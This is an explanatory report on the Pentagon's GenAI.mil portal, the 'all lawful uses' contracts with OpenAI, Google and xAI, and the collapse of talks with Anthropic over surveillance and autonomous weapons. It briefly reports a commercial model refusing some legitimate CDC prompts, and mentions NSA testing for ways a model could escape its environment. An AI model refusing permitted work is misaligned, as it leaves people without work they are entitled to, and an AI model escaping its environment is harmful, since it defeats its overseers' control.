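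When GenAI.mil launched, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026). Hegseth then told the whole workforce to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately," as quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Navy went further in a January memorandum, which made GenAI.mil mandatory for AI work with sensitive unclassified information and gave Navy organizations until 30 April to switch, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

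The Pentagon always intended to offer several models. It signed an agreement with xAI later in December and expected to add Claude, until the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

### The agreement of 9 February

In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised "a custom version of ChatGPT" for jobs such as summarizing policy documents, drafting procurement papers and preparing compliance checklists. Data entered on the portal would stay in the government's environment, and OpenAI would not train its public models on it. The announcement's only reference to terms of use was a phrase saying that the models had safeguards "supporting all lawful uses." The Pentagon's release that day, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, did not mention terms of use.

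The two press accounts of the deal seem at first to disagree. Jeans and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI dropped many of its usual restrictions on users, while Albergotti reported that it accepted the "all lawful uses" clause but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT, which could still refuse some requests.

Both can be true, since dropping a usage policy does not change the model. Suppose an Army engineer uses ChatGPT on GenAI.mil to help write the specifications for a new artillery shell. An ordinary customer making the same request might break the weapons rule that OpenAI kept in its 2024 policy, but the engineer would not, since designing shells for the Army is lawful. If the engineer then asked about the explosive filling, ChatGPT might still refuse, as it might for any other user.

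"Custom" and "the same" are also compatible. A defense official told Tucker that the military's version had to be separate from the commercial one because sensitive information cannot go into a commercial model. So the customization may mostly be in where the model runs and how the Pentagon secures it, though OpenAI could also have adjusted some refusals.

A third report, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), stated that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all "lifted their ordinary safeguards" for unclassified systems. If that includes safeguards inside the model, it contradicts Albergotti. Albergotti's version is probably closer to the truth about OpenAI, because it distinguishes between the companies, while Axios covers all of them in one sentence. It also fits OpenAI's statement at the end of February that it had been and remained unwilling to remove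 "key technical safeguards" for national security work. But OpenAI was defending itself against critics at the time, and "key" doesn't rule out removing less important ones.

Albergotti describes the clause as barring OpenAI from imposing restrictions for moral or technical reasons, but also says the standard guardrails stayed in place. Either the clause does not cover the model's refusals, or the Pentagon decided to put up with them for office work.

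OpenAI and the Pentagon did not include the contract's wording in their announcements, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has to change the model when the model refuses a lawful request, whether OpenAI can add new safeguards in later versions, and whether it can see enough of what staff do to know how they use ChatGPT. The model that went live in August may also differ from the one OpenAI described in February.

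### How much the clause matters for unclassified work

One of Axios' sources thought the clause hardly mattered on GenAI.mil, where people would use AI to make PowerPoint slides, not to develop autonomous weapons. That is mostly right, but unclassified work can come closer to military operations than making slides. In May testimony to Congress cited by Military Times, the Pentagon said nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the portal to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, which would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months. Units also write these orders for real operations.

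OpenAI and Pentagon officials both told Tucker that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat. A contract that permits all lawful uses would not hold the Pentagon to that intention.

The ban on personal data probably does more than OpenAI's terms to stop staff from using the portal to build profiles of Americans. But the Pentagon made that rule and can change it without asking OpenAI.

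### The Google and xAI deals

Google and xAI had accepted the same clause before OpenAI did. Albergotti reported that they also removed some built-in restrictions. If so, Gemini or Grok might answer the engineer's question about explosives where ChatGPT would refuse. But Albergotti did not say which restrictions the companies removed, so both models may still refuse that question.

The Department of War's announcement of the xAI agreement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, did not include the terms of use. It promised staff access to Grok at Impact Level 5 and to live information from Musk's social network X.

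xAI was also willing to go further than OpenAI on where the clause would apply. A source told Axios that xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. OpenAI, by contrast, had told Reuters that classified use would need a new or modified agreement.

That limit gave OpenAI some bargaining power. The Marine Corps guidance included plans to extend GenAI.mil to more highly classified networks, so an agreement covering the portal wherever it ran could have applied the same terms to classified work. Instead, the Pentagon had to negotiate with OpenAI again, and they signed a separate classified contract on 27 February.

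### The debate among OpenAI's staff

OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the GenAI.mil deployment, according to people who briefed Albergotti. OpenAI had reason to worry because Google employees had revolted over Project Maven. Albergotti noted that competitors could now use Google's quick agreement with the Pentagon to recruit staff who opposed military work.

OpenAI employees were divided. Some felt the company should supply the military so that Grok would not gain an advantage, according to one person familiar with the discussions. Supplying the military could also be defended on safety grounds, because if the Pentagon is going to use some model regardless, it may be better for it to use one whose refusals have not been removed. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and each one that signs makes it harder for the next to decline.

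The public protests came later and concerned classified work. Before OpenAI announced its classified contract, 96 employees signed an open letter asking its leaders to "continue to refuse" to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo*. The word "continue" suggests that the signatories did not think the GenAI.mil agreement already allowed these uses. Its written terms may have allowed them, at least where they were lawful and possible on an unclassified portal.

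Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March over the classified contract. In posts quoted by Michigan Public (2026), she wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." The February agreement seems to have drawn no comparable public protest, perhaps because few people object to the military using AI for administrative work.

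### Why ChatGPT arrived in August

Work on the military version, called ChatGPT Mil, began in February. In mid-June OpenAI still expected to launch it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It went live on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. Grok, which the Pentagon had planned to introduce in early 2026, arrived the same day.

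Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have explained why the July date slipped, but a former defense official involved in such tests described the process to Tucker as "arduous." The Pentagon has to find computing power, keep track of users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could break into it or the model could escape it.

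Adding ChatGPT took about seven times as long as Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, even though it was an established product from a willing supplier and was for unclassified use only. Later versions should be quicker to add now that the environment exists, but the target looks optimistic.

The models overlap a good deal, and the Pentagon wants staff to have a choice. The defense official who spoke to Tucker preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

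### How many people use the portal

On 22 September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million eligible personnel had used the GenAI.mil portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

Most of that growth came early. The portal had 1.1 million unique users after eight weeks, DefenseScoop reported in February. It reached 1.5 million in June (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026) and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). Officials still gave about the same number in September.

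A unique user may have logged in only once, perhaps because Hegseth told them to. Constantin (2026) overlooked this in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, calling the June figure "daily users," which would be three times Mazol's later estimate. The 80,000 in that headline is also a misleading starting point for the portal. Mazol used it for the number of people in the department who were using generative AI at the start of Trump's second term, almost a year before GenAI.mil existed.

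The newest public figure comes from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on 24 September, two days after Mazol put the portal's total since launch at 1.7 million. The two figures cannot both be current counts of the same thing. Mazol's may have been out of date, since officials had been repeating it since July, or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people. No official count from October to December appears to have resolved the difference, so half a million regular users is the more cautious measure of how widely the portal is used in daily work.

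### What users say it cannot do

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one enthusiastic official said that staff could not bring work into the official's office without running it through AI at least once. Another was far less impressed, saying that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not work inside that official's email inbox or build agents, and it had no API (application programming interface), which would let other software send requests to a model directly.

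Parts of that complaint conflict with other evidence. A user's review that DefenseScoop published in May listed API access among the features the Pentagon had added, and Harper noted that staff had created 100,000 agents on the portal by April. The official may not have had access to these features, or may have meant agents that can act across email and other programs, which are more useful than saved instructions in a chat window. The user also found that the portal handled data securely but often forced people into "clunky workarounds."

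Even if the Pentagon fixes these problems, it may not have enough computing power for everyone to use the portal heavily. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference where Mazol spoke that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted staff to use models no larger than a task requires. Agents add to the demand because an agent may call a model many times to finish one job.

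## Why did Anthropic refuse, and how did the talks fail?

The Pentagon expected Claude to join Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on its GenAI.mil portal. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, when the two sides began discussing the portal. By February 2026, they were arguing about whether the military would keep using Claude. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not drop the last two.

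Much of the evidence about the talks comes from emails that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged with Emil Michael between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on them in the August ruling for Anthropic and described the private negotiations as consistently respectful, though the public statements were not.

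### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic kept the two bans that had always applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic also called "lethal autonomous warfare."

The two bans still allowed a great deal of military work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), dated 26 February, supported lawful foreign intelligence work and called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy.

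Anthropic says it also offered to let Claude support missile defense, and to work with the Pentagon on research to make models reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted the research offer. He told Michael more than once that Anthropic would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### Why Anthropic would not allow autonomous weapons

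Anthropic set this limit because it considered current models too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense." In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said that models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved.

In ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, a source close to the company said that models behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, which in a weapon could lead to friendly fire, a failed mission or unintended escalation. For example, a model that had done well in testing might mistake refugees in abandoned army trucks for an enemy convoy. If the model controlled the weapon by itself, nobody could correct the mistake before it fired.

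Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, objected that other military suppliers don't behave this way. The maker of a fighter jet might warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but it doesn't ask the military to guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. This is a reasonable point about who should carry the risk. But a pilot can check G-force on an instrument, while no one can yet list the situations in which a language model will fail. A warning that doesn't specify what to avoid is less useful, which makes a ban easier to justify, at least for now.

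### Why Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance

Anthropic's main objection on surveillance was that lawmakers wrote the existing laws before AI could carry it out. Amodei told Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways those laws do not address. For example, he said in his public statement that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

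Anthropic considered "all lawful uses" a poor safeguard because the surveillance it feared might be lawful. Amodei made this argument in the emails too, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a technical concern that got less public attention.

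Better models could eventually remove Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, but they would strengthen its objection to surveillance, since a more capable model can build better profiles of people. To meet the surveillance objection, Congress would have to change the law or the Pentagon would have to make a binding promise.

Anthropic may have had business reasons as well as principled ones. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, noted that Amodei's stance had won support from employees and could help recruit idealistic engineers before an expected stock market listing. But Anthropic was risking its Pentagon contract and much other business. It had also taken a similar position before the dispute became public. Albergotti reported that in September it turned down requests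 from contractors working with federal law enforcement because they wanted to use its models for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

### The Pentagon's objections

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. ARY News' source said that Anthropic was not accusing the department of planning either. If both statements were true, neither side expected these uses soon, and the dispute was about who would decide whether to allow them if that changed.

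Michael told Amodei in the emails that Anthropic's limits were "just not workable." He also wrote that the military does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, which was a problem for any exception limited to defense. A battery that shoots down incoming missiles may also be able to shoot down aircraft, so officers would need to know whether the exception covered the battery or only some of its targets.

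He asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases." In January, after weeks of silence from Anthropic, he wrote that he hoped the company was closer to revising its position. Amodei restated the two limits in response, and on 15 January he explained the proposed safeguards in detail. He said the safeguards were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael later offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles."

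The Pentagon's most serious worry was that officers might have to ask a supplier for permission in an emergency. This worry came to a head in early December, when Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question, described in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them, would Anthropic refuse because of its ban on autonomous weapons?

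People familiar with the administration's view told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract had allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave much the same account, but described an intercontinental ballistic missile and put the meeting in January.

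Michael gave a milder account in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. His account supports Albergotti's date. But in his March memorandum, Michael had accused Anthropic of seeking an "approval role in the operational decision chain", which is much broader than requiring the Pentagon to ask for an exception to a ban. Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

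Amodei may have offered to discuss exceptions as they arose, and Michael may have taken this as a demand for a phone call in the middle of an attack. Writing missile defense into the contract would have solved that problem, but not the next unforeseen one. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception," which is the strongest version of the Pentagon's case. An officer with minutes to act can't wait for two companies' lawyers to decide whether a use counts as autonomous warfare.

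Anthropic could not enforce its policy on a classified network, so an officer who thought a use was necessary could go ahead and leave the contract dispute for later, unless Claude refused. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the two limits had obstructed a military operation.

The government's lawyers later cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals are a fair example of how a model can hinder legitimate work, but they were unrelated to the two limits in dispute.

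### Venezuela

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, killing scores of his guards and Venezuelan service members. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software, though it was unclear exactly how, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*.

Other reports described Claude's role differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon* (2026) cited a person familiar with the assault who said the military had used Claude to prepare for it. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said Claude was also used during the operation. Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but considered its contribution unimportant.

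These accounts are compatible, since officials could have used Claude to review intelligence before the raid and to follow events on the day. None suggests that Claude chose targets and attacked them by itself, so the raid does not appear to have broken Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always followed the company's usage policy.

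The trouble came from a conversation after the raid. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved, was alarmed that it might resist the use of Claude in a military operation, and told the Pentagon.

A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid used Claude and had implied that it disapproved, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot." Anthropic denied this. It said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon, and had not discussed it with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters." That wording does not rule out that an employee asked about the raid, but Anthropic clearly rejected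 the claim that the question expressed concern.

Michael later cited a query to a software vendor as grounds for distrusting Anthropic. Lin did not name the operation or the vendor, but the description fits this conversation. According to Lin, the written record does not show whether the Anthropic executive was asking about Claude's performance, the morality or legality of using it, or something else. Michael did not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

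The evidence that Anthropic disapproved of the raid is therefore thin and seems to rest mostly on one Palantir executive's impression. Still, the Pentagon had reason to take the report seriously, because it had no ready replacement for Claude on its classified networks and had already spent a month arguing with Anthropic about exceptions. Amodei's assurance could settle whether Anthropic had objected to this raid, but not whether it would object to a future one.

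Several people briefed on the conversation told Albergotti that it led to a rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon. On 12 January, Hegseth said in a speech about GenAI.mil that the military would not use "AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Many people took the remark to be about Anthropic. Later that month, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. He and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press.

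### The week of the ultimatum

On Tuesday 24 February, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth at the Pentagon. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he would love to work with the company. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, described the atmosphere as cold and said the meeting lasted less than an hour.

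Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday (5:01 in press accounts) to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies to meet defense needs, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

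Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory," since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. A product can be both essential and a source of risk, because the more the military depends on a supplier, the more harm the supplier can do by pulling out. But a supply chain risk designation is meant for suppliers that might sabotage a system. If Hegseth had really suspected Anthropic of that, it would have made little sense to force the company to keep providing the software. The threats are easier to understand as two ways of putting pressure on Anthropic.

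Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his own talks with the Pentagon on Wednesday. He told officials that labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk would have a chilling effect on the department's relations with the technology industry, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He also said that OpenAI, which could replace Anthropic, shared its opposition to the military using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or with autonomous weapons.

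On Thursday, Parnell publicly repeated the deadline and described the Pentagon's demand as "a simple, common-sense request." Amodei refused that evening, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede." He added that the Pentagon was entitled to choose its contractors and repeated the offer to help with a handover. On X, Michael responded by accusing Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the US military personally.

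The negotiators were still talking on Friday, and the last obstacle was surveillance. According to people briefed on the talks, Michael wanted the Pentagon to be able to collect and analyze commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and web browsing. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, The Decoder reported, Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to commit legally to leaving Americans' unclassified commercial data alone. The Pentagon refused. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, but was turned down. Shortly afterward, Hegseth said the talks were over.

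This exchange makes Parnell's assurance harder to accept at face value. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, but it would not rule out analyzing the kind of data that Anthropic thought would make such surveillance possible. Officials may have wanted to analyze the data for narrower purposes, such as finding foreign spies, and may not have considered this mass surveillance. If so, this use fell into the gray area they had complained about. Anthropic considered it the central case of mass surveillance and had described it in a public statement a day earlier.

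Before the deadline had passed, Trump announced on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out.

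A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal" and was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, which went far beyond removing Claude from military systems. Yet Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement the same day.

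Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had not heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the status of the talks. It promised to challenge any designation in court.

### "Very close"

Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts after Hegseth had called his decision final. On 2 March, Michael wrote the memorandum supporting the designation, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party." Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, thanked him for being fast, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He said he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received the letter announcing its designation.

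Lin found it hard to reconcile the email with the memorandum, and concluded that the government had been negotiating with some optimism in private while punishing Anthropic in public. A more charitable explanation is that Michael thought a better contract would remove the risk Anthropic posed under the existing terms. But his memorandum also warned that Anthropic might secretly alter its model, and no contract wording would protect the Pentagon from a company prepared to do that.

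The email also does not show which side had changed its position. In one of his last messages before the designation, Amodei had complained that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines." The two sides may have found wording that kept the limits in some form, or Michael may have been more hopeful than Amodei.

Another setback came on 4 March, when The Information published a memo that Amodei had written to employees within hours of the posts by Trump and Hegseth. In it he called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said Anthropic was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published the next day, Amodei (2026) apologized for the memo's tone and said that recent talks had been productive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) also raised the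 possibility of a settlement. The two sides did not reach one, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

If the wording really was almost settled, something else helped sink the deal, most likely politics. Anthropic had annoyed the White House for months by promoting state AI laws and criticizing chip exports to China, and in October David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, had accused it of "fear-mongering." Steven Feldstein, who studies the use of AI in war at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Washington Post that the dispute was as much about politics as about military use. Michael also had a possible conflict of interest, since financial disclosures showed he had held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor. But his position in the talks matched Hegseth's written orders, which are enough to explain it.

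Politics explains only part of the dispute, because the two sides really did disagree about bulk data and each had a defensible reason for its position. But it helps explain why the Pentagon did more than end the contract. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told the Post before the deadline that the solution was to cancel the contract. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

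## What do the classified agreements allow and forbid?

The Pentagon signed a classified contract with OpenAI on 27 February 2026, the day its talks with Anthropic ended. The contract lets the military use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that mostly follow existing rules. Amodei called its safety measures "safety theater," while OpenAI said they were stronger than Anthropic's. xAI had signed a classified agreement a few days before OpenAI, and Google signed one in April. Both accepted a similar lawful-use term, and neither is known to have kept as much control as OpenAI says it has.

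### The lawful-use grant

On 28 February, OpenAI published several paragraphs of its contract, but not the whole document. These paragraphs let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes," provided the use is consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols."

The conditions about law and operational requirements restrict very little. A lawful use is consistent with the law by definition, and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The reference to safety protocols could restrict more, but the published text leaves open whose protocols it means. OpenAI could argue that they include its own filters, and the Pentagon could reply that they include only the Pentagon's established procedures.

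OpenAI and the government described the contract in similar ways. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote that the company accepted the Pentagon's wording but required the contract to define the laws that constrain the Pentagon on surveillance and autonomy. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes her post. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, wrote in a post reproduced by TheWrap that the contract "flows from the touchstone of 'all lawful use'" and refers to certain existing legal authorities.

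### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI summarizes its limit on weapons as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems," but the limit in the contract is narrower. The contract bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also bars the Pentagon from letting the model take over other high-stakes decisions, but only where existing rules require human approval.

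Under these terms, the officer in the earlier example could have the model rank the forty sites, because a person would still choose what to strike. The published clause would also let the model attack the sites on its own if Pentagon policy allowed the weapon involved to attack without human control, which Anthropic's ban would have forbidden.

The contract also cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The Pentagon already had to follow that directive, but naming it in the contract could give OpenAI grounds to complain if the Pentagon skipped the tests.

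When Altman announced the deal, he described the weapons principle as "human responsibility for the use of force" and said the Pentagon already "reflects" it in law and policy (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that this wording was close to long-standing Pentagon policy and less strict than Anthropic's limit. Glover pointed out that "responsibility" could mean only that someone answers for an attack afterward, whereas Anthropic seemed to want people involved before or during it.

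### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI has a stronger argument against autonomous weapons, based on where the model runs. The agreement allows deployment only in "cloud networks," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). It does not cover "edge devices," which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that its contract therefore could not permit a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on the device.

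The restriction has some practical effect. A drone that relied on a distant server, unlike one with its own model, could not keep hunting for targets after losing its connection. But the Pentagon currently gives up little by accepting the restriction. A Google DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that today's large language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone.

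Restricting a model to the cloud also does not keep it out of an attack. An unnamed source told The Verge, as relayed by Glover, that large algorithms in the cloud do much of the work that leads up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets. The D.C. Circuit considered it technically possible for Claude, which also ran in a cloud, to carry out a strike by itself. The Verge's source also said that mass surveillance requires so much data that it would almost have to happen in the cloud, so the restriction offers no protection against it.

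### Surveillance in the first version

Under the February text, the Pentagon's handling of private information in intelligence work had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, several legal authorities on surveillance and Pentagon directives. The Pentagon could not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities." Nor could it use the model for law enforcement inside the United States, except where the law let the military take part.

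Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that a word like "unconstrained" did not create a complete prohibition and gave the company's leaders "optionality." A program that searched every American's records under a written procedure would arguably count as constrained.

Axios' *Scoop* reported that the term "private information" would also have left location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers "up for grabs."

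### The March amendment

The deal caused a backlash among ChatGPT users and OpenAI's employees, and Altman asked Emil Michael to rework it. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy." On 2 March, OpenAI published two new clauses and described a separate assurance about intelligence agencies.

| Subject | First version, 27 February | Amendment, 2 March |
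|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" | No intentional domestic surveillance, which the Pentagon understands to include "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Data covered | "Private information" | Also "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Intelligence agencies | Rules for "intelligence activities," with no agency excluded in the published text | The Pentagon affirmed that agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement |
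| Autonomous weapons | Barred where existing rules require human control | No new wording |

The explicit reference to purchased data was an improvement. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have obtained some contractual guarantee against "certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance."

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" narrow that guarantee. Without them, the Pentagon might breach the contract whenever an analyst uploaded a file that happened to contain an American's name. But they also make the purpose of a search more important than its results. Suppose an analyst has the model search purchased phone-location records for associates of a foreign arms dealer, and the answer includes the movements of two hundred Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it meant to track only the dealer's network.

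Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, wrote in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the word "intentionally" might "swallow the prohibition" on domestic surveillance unless the contract defined that term to cover foreseeable incidental results or controlled how the Pentagon handled them. Tillipman added that compliance could come to depend on how officials described a use instead of what it did.

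Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, suggested that the government could interpret "surveillance" as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does, which would exclude the analysis of commercial data. But that reading would make the amendment's explicit reference to commercial data pointless. Carson's other objections are stronger. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might require watching people over time, which would leave the Pentagon free to ask a single question, such as who had visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The clause also records what "the Department understands" instead of stating a prohibition, and a government lawyer could try to exploit the difference.

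The published text does not define "personal or identifiable information" either. The two sides could disagree about whether the term covers phone records without names, even if a model could easily match the records to their owners.

On Friday the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic a legal commitment on commercial data, and by Monday it had accepted this wording from OpenAI. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place," and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas." Tillipman instead explained that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the government interprets. Both explanations may be partly right, and the qualifiers probably made the wording easier for the Pentagon to accept.

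### The NSA and other intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon had affirmed that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use the service, and any work for them would require a new agreement. Altman called such an agreement "a follow-on modification," which suggests that the two parties could lift the exclusion by amending the contract again.

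OpenAI reported the exclusion separately from the two clauses it quoted, and Carson worried that the contract might not contain it. Even if it does, some people who do intelligence work for the Pentagon don't belong to an intelligence agency, so an analyst on Central Command's staff might still be able to use the model to study intercepted messages.

In August, a top official said the NSA wanted access to "all" frontier models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency was then taking a key role in a voluntary government program for testing models. Testing a model is different from using it for surveillance, so the remark does not show that the Pentagon had lifted OpenAI's exclusion.

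### Do OpenAI's limits go beyond existing law?

Many critics concluded that the contract mostly repeated rules the Pentagon already had to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post based on readers' research into national security law, argued that the existing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of them at will. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the law does not restrict the bulk analysis of purchased data, a gap Amodei had also pointed out.

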